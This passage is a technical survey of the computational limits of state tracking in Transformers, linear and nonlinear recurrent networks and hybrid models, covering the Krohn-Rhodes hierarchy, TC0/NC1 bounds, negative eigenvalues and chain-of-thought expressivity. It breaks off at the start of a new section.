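*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts word problems into four levels. The hierarchy is based on a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes that a cascade of simple machines can simulate any finite monoid. In a cascade, each machine reads the input and the states of the machines before it. The three-cup shortcut is a small cascade in which the first machine tracks whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and the second uses this to add or subtract modulo 3.

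Only four kinds of building block are needed. A write-once switch stays on after its first use. A flip-flop stores the latest of two possible values. A modular counter adds modulo a prime number p. The fourth kind consists of the non-commutative simple groups, such as A5, which do not break down into smaller groups and in which the order of operations matters.

| Level | Line of code | Building blocks | Transformers that reach it |
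|---|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | `let x = 4` | Write-once switches | Softmax, fixed precision: exactly this level |
| Aperiodic | `var x = 4` | Flip-flops | Unique hard attention: exactly this level. Softmax, mixed precision: only part of it |
| Soluble | `x = x + 5` | Flip-flops and modular counters | Averaging hard attention, logarithmic precision: exactly this level if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| General finite | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | All of them | None with logarithmic precision if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

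Each level includes the ones above it in the table. In an r-trivial monoid, two elements are the same if further updates can turn each into the other. In an aperiodic monoid, repeating any update eventually has no further effect, so xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹ for some n. The languages recognized by finite aperiodic monoids are the star-free languages, which include bracket matching with bounded nesting. A monoid is soluble, or solvable, if every group it contains is solvable.

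The lines of code are only a rough guide. Counting with `x = x + 5` is a finite problem only if x wraps around at some maximum. Swaps reach the top level only with at least five variables. The paper's benchmark, StateBench, uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 variables plus a temporary one for making the swaps, and its problems with 2 or 4 variables are algebraically soluble, even when labeled general finite. But `x = x + y` can be harder than it looks. If x, y and z each hold one bit, adding them to one another modulo 2 already generates a non-solvable group.

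StateBench also uses the dependence on wording, by taking a problem that contains swaps and replacing each copying step with the value it would have copied. The variables take the same values as before, but the problem drops from the general finite level to the aperiodic one.

### What lower precision rules out

The first row of the Transformer results comes from Li and Cotterell's work on fixed-precision softmax and depends on how the network sums its attention weights. With ordinary floating-point addition from left to right, rounding can let a fixed-precision network recognise some aperiodic languages outside the first level.

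Softmax networks with extra precision only inside the attention sum (mixed precision) solve only some aperiodic problems. The paper cites a 2026 result by Yang, Veseli and colleagues that these are exactly the languages one can build by cascading bounded bracket matching.

These networks therefore cannot implement a flip-flop at every input length. If they could, they could solve every aperiodic problem by cascading flip-flops. So in this model, a Transformer can match brackets with bounded nesting but cannot always report the latest value of a variable that keeps changing. A Transformer with unique hard attention can do this because it can attend directly to the latest write.

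### Why averaging hard attention reaches the soluble level

The first part of the proof, the upper bound, combines two facts already established. Transformers with averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision stay within TC0, and every non-solvable monoid contains a non-solvable group, whose word problem is NC1-complete by Barrington's theorem. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such transformer can solve that word problem.

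For the lower bound, the paper builds a network out of blocks, with the same weights at every input length.

1. A flip-flop takes one layer. An attention head gives writes a higher score than updates that change nothing, and a small bonus that grows with position makes it select the latest write.
2. A counter modulo p takes eight layers. For each value r, one head counts how often r has occurred so far. Further layers compute the remainder of each count after division by p. A feedforward network multiplies each remainder by its value r, adds the results and reduces the sum modulo p.
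3. To form a cascade, the network stacks the blocks. Between two blocks, a feedforward network looks up the next block's input from the states computed so far. This takes only a finite table, because each block has finitely many states.

Suppose the counter adds modulo 3 and the input is 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. The value 1 occurs twice and the value 2 three times, so dividing these counts by 3 leaves remainders of 2 and 0. The result is 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 2, which is also the remainder when the full sum, 8, is divided by 3.

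Counting each value separately keeps the numbers small enough for Merrill and Sabharwal's lemma for computing remainders, which works only for numbers no larger than the current position i. A count never exceeds i, but the sum of the inputs can be as large as (p − 1)i.

A cascade of k blocks, r of them counters, needs k + 7r layers. Three cups need a counter modulo 2 and one modulo 3, which takes 16 layers. Four cups need three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3, which takes 32. Smaller networks may exist for both, but neither layer count grows with the number of swaps. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved a similar result in 2023 for networks whose weights can change with the input length.

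The paper's abstract states that certain Transformers recognise exactly the soluble regular languages, but it doesn't mention the condition TC0 ≠ NC1. That condition is needed to show that these Transformers recognise no other regular languages, though not to construct Transformers that recognise the soluble ones.

It is not known whether networks with softmax attention and logarithmic precision can solve every word problem at the soluble level. The same upper bound applies to them, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot solve any word problem above that level. They can go beyond the aperiodic level, since softmax networks can compute Parity, which is a counter modulo 2. But in the known constructions, the margin between "even" and "odd" shrinks as the input grows. To use such a counter in a cascade, a network would have to turn that small difference back into a clear state before the next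 block uses it.

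## How far do more layers or a recurrent memory extend the reach?

Adding a few layers doubles the number of updates a Transformer can follow, so a network with about 100 layers could in principle track any small finite system through millions of updates. But no fixed number of layers is enough for sequences of every length unless TC0 equals NC1. A recurrent network can handle every length with a single layer, but several popular recurrent designs that train quickly have the same TC0 limit as Transformers. Changing how these designs update their memory can remove this limit.

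### Merging updates in pairs

The pairwise merging that puts every regular language in NC1 also works inside a Transformer with causal masking. In the first round, each position attends to the position just before it and combines that position's swap with its own. In the second round it attends two positions back, and in the third, four. Position 8 covers swaps 7 and 8 after one round, 5 to 8 after two, and 1 to 8 after three. Each further round doubles the number of swaps a position can cover.

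During these rounds, each vector holds a rearrangement rather than the ball's location. For a general automaton, it holds a table that gives the resulting state for every starting state.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that this method works for every finite automaton. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the vector length grows in proportion to the number of states. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates.

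If each head reads only a fixed number of positions, the number of layers must grow at least logarithmically with input length for the output to depend on every token. For example, if each layer has one head that reads one position, a vector depends on at most two vectors from the layer below, so after L layers it depends on at most 2ᴸ tokens. Heads that average over the whole input don't have this limit, so a fixed number of layers can count the swaps of two cups at any input length.

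Solvable automata, such as the one for three cups, need only a fixed number of layers, whatever the input length. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, that number grows roughly as the square of the number of states. However, the width of the network's vectors can grow exponentially with the number of states, and its feedforward networks grow with the input length because they store the remainder for every possible count.

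Some automata have even shorter shortcuts. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a row of n squares and stays put when it hits a wall. Two layers are enough to track its position for any n if the network can also take a maximum. The network finds the last time the robot was at a wall and counts the moves since then.

### Learned shortcuts are brittle

Liu and colleagues trained Transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata to see whether training finds shortcuts. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the network had to give the state after every symbol. For each automaton, some network reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind, even for S5. On the task that needed the most layers, accuracy was 7.9% with one layer, 51.8% with eight, 97.2% with twelve and 99.9% with sixteen. These figures are for the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

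The same networks did worse on Parity when Liu and colleagues made ones more or less common than in training. Each training bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only about one in a thousand 100-bit strings had more than 65 ones. The errors occurred on strings with unusual numbers of ones. This fits a network that counts the ones and has memorised which counts are even, without learning what to do with counts it hasn't seen.

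Accuracy also fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the positions during training helped, because the network then trained on all the position encodings it would need, but this did not fully solve the problem. A recurrent LSTM had perfect accuracy in all these tests. It also learned S5 when the training data omitted most of the intermediate states, whereas Transformers could fail.

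### How many layers each doubling costs

The logarithmic shortcut of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length and omits the step that adds a layer's input to its output. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed both simplifications, assuming averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision. One of their constructions repeats a single block of eight layers and uses the same weights at every input length. It has 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers in total for n updates, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the layers can all have different weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

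They then trained ordinary Transformers on A5, the smallest non-solvable group, with 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 updates. For each network they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate, and they kept the best result from several runs. With vectors of 512 numbers and between 6 and 24 layers, the results fitted this line well (r² = 0.93):

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

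So the trained networks needed 4.8 more layers for each doubling of the length, compared with four in the construction. The table gives the number of updates that each formula allows. In the last column, the values for 32 or more layers are extrapolated from the experiment.

| Layers | Construction with one repeated block | Construction with different weights | Line fitted to trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
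| 24 | 2 | 16 | about 310 |
| 32 | 4 | 64 | about 1,000 |
| 80 | 256 | 262,144 | about 1 million |
| 100 | 2,048 | 8.4 million | about 18 million |

Merrill and Sabharwal give higher figures for the construction with different weights, 107 updates for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, because they don't round to whole rounds. At 24 layers, the trained networks handled longer sequences than either construction, but they only had to be right on 95% of random sequences, while the constructions are right on every sequence.

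For a language model with about 100 layers, a rough estimate is therefore 8 to 18 million updates. This extrapolates from networks with at most 24 layers and assumes that the model can devote every layer to this task. A real model also needs layers to work out what the text says and which words describe updates. If it had only 25 layers left for tracking updates, the construction would cover 32 updates and the fitted line would give about 360. Because the reach is exponential in the number of layers, a modest error in the number of available layers changes the estimate greatly.

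### Width, written steps and repeated layers

Making a network wider extends its reach much less efficiently than adding layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained six-layer networks with vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. The number of updates the networks could track, n, fitted n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, where w is the length of the vectors, so doubling the width added only about seven updates. If this fit held at larger widths, a six-layer network would need vectors of nearly 700 trillion numbers to match the 310 updates of a 24-layer network. This is consistent with theory, which shows that a network with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even if its width grows as any fixed power of the input length.

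A model can also write intermediate tokens before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a Transformer remains within TC0 if the number of tokens it writes is proportional to log n, whereas the same growth in layers lets it recognize every regular language. The comparison somewhat favors layers, because an extra layer adds computation at every position in the input, not just at one as an extra token does.

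Logarithmically many layers are also enough to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of n points, which is probably harder than any word problem. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers and n³ blank tokens as working space. With 32 layers, it handles up to 128 points and takes about two million blank tokens. With 80 layers, the limit is 2.1 billion points, which they describe as practically unbounded, but an input of that size would need about 10²⁸ blank tokens.

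The construction with a repeated block is a looped Transformer, which runs the same layers several times and can make more passes for longer inputs, so one set of weights works at every length. The main difficulty is that each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so values left over from one pass can interfere with the next, and the construction has to erase them. Looping also takes extra time because the passes must run one after another. Even logarithmically many passes are not enough to evaluate an arbitrary Boolean circuit, unless every problem with an efficient algorithm also has an extremely fast parallel one.

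### Why many recurrent models share the TC0 bound

A recurrent network keeps the current state in memory, so it does not need a shortcut. One layer can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of any length. But the classical update applies a nonlinear function σ at each token, which makes it impractical to merge neighbouring updates during training.

State-space models and other linear recurrent networks leave σ out of this step:

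hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here Aₜ is a matrix and bₜ a vector, and both can depend on the current token. Two neighbouring updates now combine into one of the same form, with matrix A₂A₁ and vector A₂b₁ + b₂. A computer can therefore merge the updates in pairs during training, as a Transformer merges swaps, and finish in a number of rounds proportional to log n.

Whether such a model can do hard state tracking depends on its matrices. Expanded, hₜ is a sum in which each earlier vector bⱼ is multiplied by all the matrices that come after it. TC0 circuits can compute this sum if they can compute the matrix products. Merrill and colleagues show that they can for two well-known designs, S4 (unrelated to the group S4) and Mamba. In S4, every token has the same matrix, so each product is a power of that matrix. In Mamba, the matrices differ between tokens but are diagonal, so each number in the memory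 has its own multiplier and the products reduce to multiplying ordinary numbers.

Neither model can therefore solve the word problem of S5 with logarithmic precision unless TC0 equals NC1. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends the limit on Mamba to precision where the number of bits grows as any fixed power of the input length.

Multiplying unrestricted matrices, by contrast, is enough to solve the S5 word problem, because a matrix can rearrange the entries of a vector. Merrill and colleagues built a variant of S4 in which each token selects its own full matrix, and proved that one layer of it can recognise any regular language.

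The experiments compared five kinds of network on three groups with 60 elements each: A5, a solvable group in which order matters, and addition modulo 60. A single layer of the new variant or of a classical recurrent network learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences in both groups where order matters. The TC0 limit does not explain why they needed more layers for the solvable group. Either the networks could not represent a solution with a fixed number of layers, or training did not find one. Later constructions show that Transformers with averaging hard attention can represent such a solution, which makes a training failure more plausible for Transformers.

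### Letting the memory change sign

Mamba's multipliers are further restricted to values between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters using a memory that holds a single number h, starting at 0. When the network reads a 1, it multiplies h by −1, which Mamba cannot do, and adds 1. When it reads a 0, it leaves h unchanged. For the input 1011, h becomes 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 correctly signals an odd number of 1s.

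With a multiplier of ½ instead of −1, a row of 1s gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. The values approach 2 until rounding makes them identical, and the memory no longer shows whether the number of 1s is even or odd. With a multiplier of 1, the memory holds a count of the 1s, but the count eventually becomes too large for any fixed precision.

For matrices, the eigenvalues take the place of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the vector. Grazzi and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network with fixed precision cannot compute Parity at every length if all the eigenvalues of its matrices are positive or zero. This also applies to DeltaNet, a linear recurrent model whose matrices are not diagonal. They have the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length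 1 and β is between 0 and 1, so one eigenvalue is 1 − β and the others are 1.

Replacing β with 2β fixes this by letting this eigenvalue go down to −1. Suppose the memory holds two numbers, k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is 1. The original matrix replaces both numbers with their average, which loses the difference between them, while the new matrix swaps them.

With negative eigenvalues, a diagonal model can compute Parity, but it stays within TC0 because it still multiplies ordinary numbers. Counting modulo 3 requires matrices that are not triangular, which rules out diagonal models. With the wider eigenvalue range, DeltaNet's matrices can swap entries, so one layer can follow any series of swaps of two objects, including the shell game with five cups, which is NC1-complete. An arbitrary rearrangement of five objects can take four swaps, so a model that must perform a rearrangement at each token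 may need to multiply four such matrices per token. Grazzi and colleagues prove that networks built from products of these matrices can recognise every regular language.

The change also works in training, at least on simple tasks. Diagonal models trained on Parity with up to 40 bits improved from chance to perfect accuracy on strings of up to 256 bits. Language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters trained stably with the wider range and performed about as well as the originals.

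Results on harder tasks are mixed. Mishra and colleagues trained several recurrent networks on length-128 sequences of rearrangements of three objects. Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also let its memory fade, failed to learn the task even with negative eigenvalues. One possible reason is that rotating three objects takes two swaps, while the single matrix it applies per token can perform only one. A version that multiplies two matrices per token was nearly perfect up to length 256 but got worse beyond that. Two nonlinear networks were at least 99.5% accurate up to length 512.

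### Olmo Hybrid

Unlike attention, recurrent memory has a fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long input for later use. Sanford and colleagues study a task in which the network finds the previous occurrence of the current symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this k times. Transformers can do this with a number of layers proportional to log k, but recurrent networks, including Mamba, cannot do it at a reasonable size.

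Hybrid models therefore combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *Olmo Hybrid* describes a task that needs both. A program stores a long list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list, swaps the variables many times, and then reads the bit that one of them points to. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that a hybrid with negative eigenvalues can do this at any length, while a recurrent network alone cannot, and a Transformer alone cannot if TC0 and NC1 differ. Small trained hybrids were essentially perfect at every length tested. Without negative eigenvalues, their accuracy fell to 57% with 128 swaps and 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%.

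The Allen Institute for AI then trained a hybrid language model with 7 billion parameters, in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, and compared it with Olmo 3, a Transformer of nearly the same size with largely the same training setup. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer. Results from smaller models suggest that this reduction grows with model size. A Transformer is projected to need about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

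| Test | Stage of training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | After pretraining | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Code | After pretraining | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Code | After further training on selected data | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Long inputs (64,000 tokens) | After adaptation to long inputs, same method | 70.9 | 76.9 |

Better state tracking may not be the reason for these gains. The paper gives running code as an example of a task that needs state tracking, yet the hybrid was behind on code after pretraining and only slightly ahead later. The paper's more general explanation is that language modelling is a large collection of separate tasks, so a network that can represent more of them learns more from each token. That is plausible, but the main comparison replaces one kind of layer with another, which changes several properties at once. A 7-billion-parameter hybrid without negative eigenvalues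 would be a more direct test.

A hybrid model does not necessarily have this ability. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use similar recurrent layers without the extension to negative eigenvalues.

### The cost in parallel training

Linear recurrence does not slow training much. With slightly fewer and smaller heads, Olmo Hybrid processed training text a little faster than Olmo 3 in early tests. Linear recurrence also saves memory when generating text. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte regardless of input length, while a full attention layer with the same general settings stores 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

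Nonlinear recurrence is much slower because the steps have to run in order, and each step is a small calculation that uses graphics processors inefficiently. Existing methods can pad a batch of four texts to sixteen to suit the hardware, which wastes three quarters of the recurrence's computation. Other researchers have tried to compute all the steps at once by guessing every state and repeatedly correcting the guesses, but Mishra and colleagues consider this impractical at scale without restrictions that make the network less expressive.

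One solution is to use nonlinear recurrence sparingly. The nonlinear layer M²RNN has a matrix as its memory, which makes each step large enough to use the hardware well without padding. Replacing a single recurrent layer of a hybrid model with M²RNN kept training speed within 6% of the original on texts of 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. It improved accuracy about as much as replacing all the recurrent layers. In theory, even one M²RNN layer can simulate any finite automaton.

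## What changes when the model writes out intermediate steps?

A model that writes down the state after every update can track any system with finitely many states through an input of any length, because producing each new token takes only one update. Researchers call these written tokens a chain of thought. A fixed-depth Transformer cannot track every such system in a single forward pass unless TC0 equals NC1. A few written tokens add little power, but a chain as long as the input is enough to recognize every regular language, provided the model writes the right tokens.

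### Five cups and four swaps

Suppose a ball is under the first cup in a row of five. Someone swaps the cups at positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5. Tracking the ball through an unlimited number of swaps is an NC1-complete problem. A model with a chain of thought writes the ball's starting position and then its position after each swap.

| Latest token written | Next swap | Token to write |
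|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 |

Each row takes one lookup in a table of 50 entries, one for each combination of five positions and ten possible swaps. The table stays the same size however many swaps the game has. The model writes the position computed in its top layer as a token, which then enters the bottom layer as input, so the model gets another full pass through its layers for every swap.

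The model also has to find the right swap to apply. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to do this for any finite automaton. One attention head averages the values of a start symbol (1) and the earlier written tokens (0 each). At the third written token the average is 1/3, which corresponds to the third swap. Layer normalisation turns this fraction into a direction that matches only input position 3, much as Yao and colleagues' network compares bracket counts. A second head copies the swap from that position, and a feedforward network looks up the new state.

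### Writing down a stack

To match brackets, the model can write the whole stack after each symbol. Given `( [ ) ]`, it writes `(` and then `( [`. The third symbol is a round closing bracket, but the latest stack ends in a square bracket, so the model writes an error mark. Each step only copies the previous stack and adds or removes one symbol at the end.

Copying the stack after every bracket makes the chain long when the nesting is deep. A string that opens 50 brackets and then closes them all requires 2,500 stack symbols, and the total grows with the square of the string's length. If nesting depth has a fixed limit, a single token can represent the whole stack, which makes the chain as short as the one for the cups. Without a limit, the model can write just the change at each step, such as "add a round bracket" or "remove one". It then finds the top of the stack by looking back for the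 latest addition at the current depth.

### How the power grows with the number of tokens

The table gives the main theorems, mostly as Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise them. The result on circuits comes from Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written tokens | What fixed-depth Transformers can compute | Attention | Precision |
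|---|---|---|---|
| Order log n | Nothing outside AC0 | Softmax | Fixed |
| Order log n | Nothing outside TC0 | Softmax | Logarithmic |
| Order n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time | Averaging hard | Logarithmic |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time | Averaging hard | Logarithmic |
| T | Anything a Boolean circuit with T gates computes | Softmax | Fixed, with vectors of order log n numbers |
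| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine computes | Averaging hard | Arbitrary |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine computes | Softmax | Logarithmic |

A logarithmic chain adds little because a circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. Ten tokens with two possible values each allow only 1,024 chains. With 1,000 such tokens, the number of chains has about 300 digits, so this method no longer works.

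At fixed precision, a model whose chain of intermediate steps grows linearly with the input is provably more powerful than one limited to a single pass. A single pass can only compute functions in AC0, which does not contain Parity, but a model can solve Parity by writing after each bit whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At logarithmic precision, we need the unproved assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1 to conclude that a linear chain lets a model recognize regular languages that a single pass cannot.

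Merrill and Sabharwal also assume a slightly more general layer normalisation than practical models use, in which the network can normalise a selected part of a vector. The result on circuits is limited in a different way, because it allows the network to change with the input length, so the position encodings can specify how the circuit's gates connect. In experiments by Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy on combining rearrangements, especially for networks with few layers.

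The model can also write its steps in ordinary mathematical notation. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that Transformers of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve equations by writing out the derivation. For example, a model can rewrite 7 × (6 − 4) as 7 × 2 and then as 14.

### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a tape divided into cells. At each step, its head reads one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. The tape can grow without limit, so the Transformer cannot store it in one vector. Instead, each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To write the next token, the network does the following:

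1. It adds up the moves so far to find where the head is.
2. It finds the latest earlier step at which the head was at the same cell.
3. It reads the symbol written at that step and looks up what the machine does next.

Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to +1, so the head is at cell 1. It was last there at the second step, when it wrote B, so it now reads B. If the head has never visited a cell, the network uses the original input symbol or a blank.

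Averaging attention computes the sum of the moves divided by the position, and layer normalisation removes the division. Simulating each step of the machine takes one token, so a polynomial-time program needs polynomially many tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a Transformer for polynomially many tokens in polynomial time. Transformers that generate polynomially many tokens can therefore solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time.

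### Counting with softmax attention

This simulation requires a head to pick out one earlier step exactly, and nobody knew how to do that with softmax attention at every length. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by simulating a counter machine. This machine has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and it can compute anything a Turing machine can. Each written token represents one operation, so the network can find a counter's value by counting the tokens that raise it and those that lower it.

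For Parity, the machine repeatedly subtracts 2 from the number of 1s. With four 1s, the network writes "subtract" twice, reaches zero and accepts. With three 1s, the count goes from 3 to 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the network rejects.

Counts ignore order, and without position encodings this kind of network cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues add a relative position encoding, which adjusts attention according to the positions of both tokens. The network then writes filler tokens until the current length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. For an input of 20 letters, this takes more than two million tokens. The theorem therefore shows that softmax attention is enough in principle, but it does not give a practical way to run a program.

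The position encoding also mattered in training. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on five arithmetic tasks, including testing for primes, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On longer binary inputs, of 101 to 300 symbols, accuracy was 100% with the relative encoding and at most 0.4% without it. But when the inputs were rows of identical letters, such as five a's for the number 5, networks without position encodings were at least 99.7% accurate.

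### How many tokens are necessary

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a minimum chain length under unique hard attention. The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing input symbols. After the first round of fixing, every vector computed from the input depends on at most c of the remaining symbols. In a network with L layers and H heads per layer, each written token can then be determined by fixing at most cHL more symbols. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the whole chain, including the answer, can be determined while most of the input is still free. As in Hahn's proof, such a model can't compute Parity, because flipping any free symbol changes the correct answer.

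| Task | Tokens needed, at least | Known chain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | Order n | Running parity, order n |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers | Order n | Fourier transform, order n log n for all digits |
| Median of n numbers | Order n | Lower half in order, order n |
| Whether a path connects two points in a directed graph without cycles | Order E log V, for E links and V points | Breadth-first search, order E log V |

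To recognize a regular language, a network with unique hard attention needs either no written tokens, if the language is in AC0, or a number proportional to the input length, if it is not. The proof holds for any numerical precision and any position encoding, and it does not rely on a conjecture about circuits.

These bounds concern the worst case and do not carry over to other kinds of attention. Softmax networks can compute Parity without writing intermediate tokens, although training rarely produces such a solution. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other form of attention allows chains that are both short and learnable.

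Their experiments suggest that a model can skip some steps. They trained networks on Parity with up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th running parity in the chain. This worked up to about k = 3. On the median task, even leaving out every second number caused some failures. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, wrote chains whose length grew at least in proportion to the input length on Parity and multiplication.

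### Shorter chains for ordinary programs

Simulating a Turing machine wastes tokens because its head has to travel cell by cell to reach stored data, whereas an ordinary computer can jump to any memory address. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that simulates such a computer directly. Whenever the program stores a value, the model writes the address and the value in binary. To read from an address, it looks up the latest entry with that address.

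A program that takes t steps on an input of length n then needs order t log(n + t) tokens if it uses only simple operations such as addition and comparison. If it also uses multiplication and division, it needs order t log²(n + t). For a program with a million simple steps, the logarithm is about 20, so the chain has tens of millions of tokens, up to a constant factor. Having the model simulate a Turing machine that runs the program could take a trillion. Much shorter chains are impossible in general, because the number of tokens needed to write a number with a fixed set of symbols grows in proportion to its length in bits, which here is about 20.

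The method works with unique hard attention and fixed precision if the length of the vectors grows as log² n. When the vectors have fixed length and the model uses averaging hard attention and logarithmic precision, Li and colleagues have to add either a continuous chain of thought, in which the model feeds vectors back into itself along with the written tokens, or a linear recurrent layer. Nobody knows whether a plain Transformer with vectors of fixed length can do the same.

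A recurrent layer can sometimes make written intermediate steps unnecessary. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) studies a task in which the model reads n bits and then a position j. The model must output bit j if the number of 1s is even, and the opposite of bit j if the number is odd. At constant precision, one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers solve the task without writing any intermediate tokens. The recurrent layer tracks the parity, and attention finds the requested bit.

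Attention layers alone need a chain whose length grows at least as some power of n. Gated DeltaNet layers alone need at least n − 1 bits of memory, because they have to store the string before they see which bit to report. With less memory they fail even if they can write unlimited tokens. Unlike the similar result in *Olmo Hybrid*, this separation requires no conjecture. (The task writes each bit twice, so that Gated DeltaNet can track parity without negative eigenvalues.)

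### Tokens without content

A pause token is a filler symbol, such as a dot, that carries no information about the input. Pause tokens give the network more positions to compute at, but the network processes them all in the same forward pass. London and Kanade (2025) determine how much this helps networks whose vectors have on the order of log n entries in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*.

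At fixed precision, networks with polynomially many pause tokens compute exactly AC0, and at logarithmic precision they compute exactly TC0. To simulate a circuit, each pause token represents a gate or a connection between gates. One layer copies values along the connections and the next computes the gates, so two layers simulate one level of the circuit. If the weights can differ for each input length, fixed-precision networks without pause tokens compute strictly less than AC0. No comparable separation is known at logarithmic precision.

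Pause tokens do not increase the number of sequential steps. London and Kanade prove that for any number of layers, some functions in AC0 require more layers even with polynomially many pause tokens. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve the game with five cups using polynomially many pause tokens, but it can if it writes one position per swap.

They tested the effect on Parity with two-layer networks and strings of 20 to 300 bits. With causal masking and no pause tokens, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Without causal masking, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits. Adding one pause token per input bit to the masked network gave better results than removing the mask.

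However, without extra training signals, no network did better than chance at any length. At the j-th pause token, the network was trained to predict whether the string had at least j ones. The masked network without pause tokens was trained to predict the running parity instead, because only its last position could attend to the whole string. The networks therefore differed in their training signals as well as their number of tokens.

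In the Parity experiments by Amiri and colleagues, dots helped much less than a full chain of written parities. They also prove that under unique hard attention, no polynomial number of dots is enough for Parity. Results on language models are consistent with this. According to London and Kanade, models trained from the start with up to 50 pause tokens improved on question answering and mathematics, but an existing model performed worse when its chain of thought was replaced with dots.

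### When written steps go wrong

In these constructions, every written token is correct. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without an error about 90% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 37% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 99% of the time, it can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors may not be independent and a model that checks its work can correct some of them.

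The effect of an error depends on the task. A swap always sends different positions to different positions, so if the model writes the wrong position for the ball, it will stay wrong through later swaps unless another error happens to correct it. When a program overwrites a variable, an earlier mistake about its value no longer matters. The five-cup game is hard for a single forward pass, and a model that writes out its steps will still get the wrong answer if it makes a single mistake in tracking the ball.

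The constructions always write the most probable token. Practical systems often choose at random among several probable tokens, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, and this can add errors.

A model may also leave out steps it needs. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that their constructions do not show that a Transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. If a model writes "after several more swaps, the ball is at position 4", it must compute all those swaps in one pass, and the extra words help no more than pause tokens would. Training a model to give shorter explanations could remove steps the task requires.

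Mozer and colleagues point out that writing down every small change can also waste computation and use up the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. If each swap and each written position takes one token, a model with a 256,000-token window can follow at most about 128,000 swaps.

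## Why do trained Transformers miss solutions they could represent?

One explanation is that some solutions are fragile. The weights that compute Parity on long strings stop working after tiny changes, which probably makes them hard for training to find. Another is that training tends to find methods based on counting, and some tasks, such as reporting the latest value of a variable, have no counting method that works at every length. Both explanations fit many experiments, but each has exceptions.

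### Failing on eight bits

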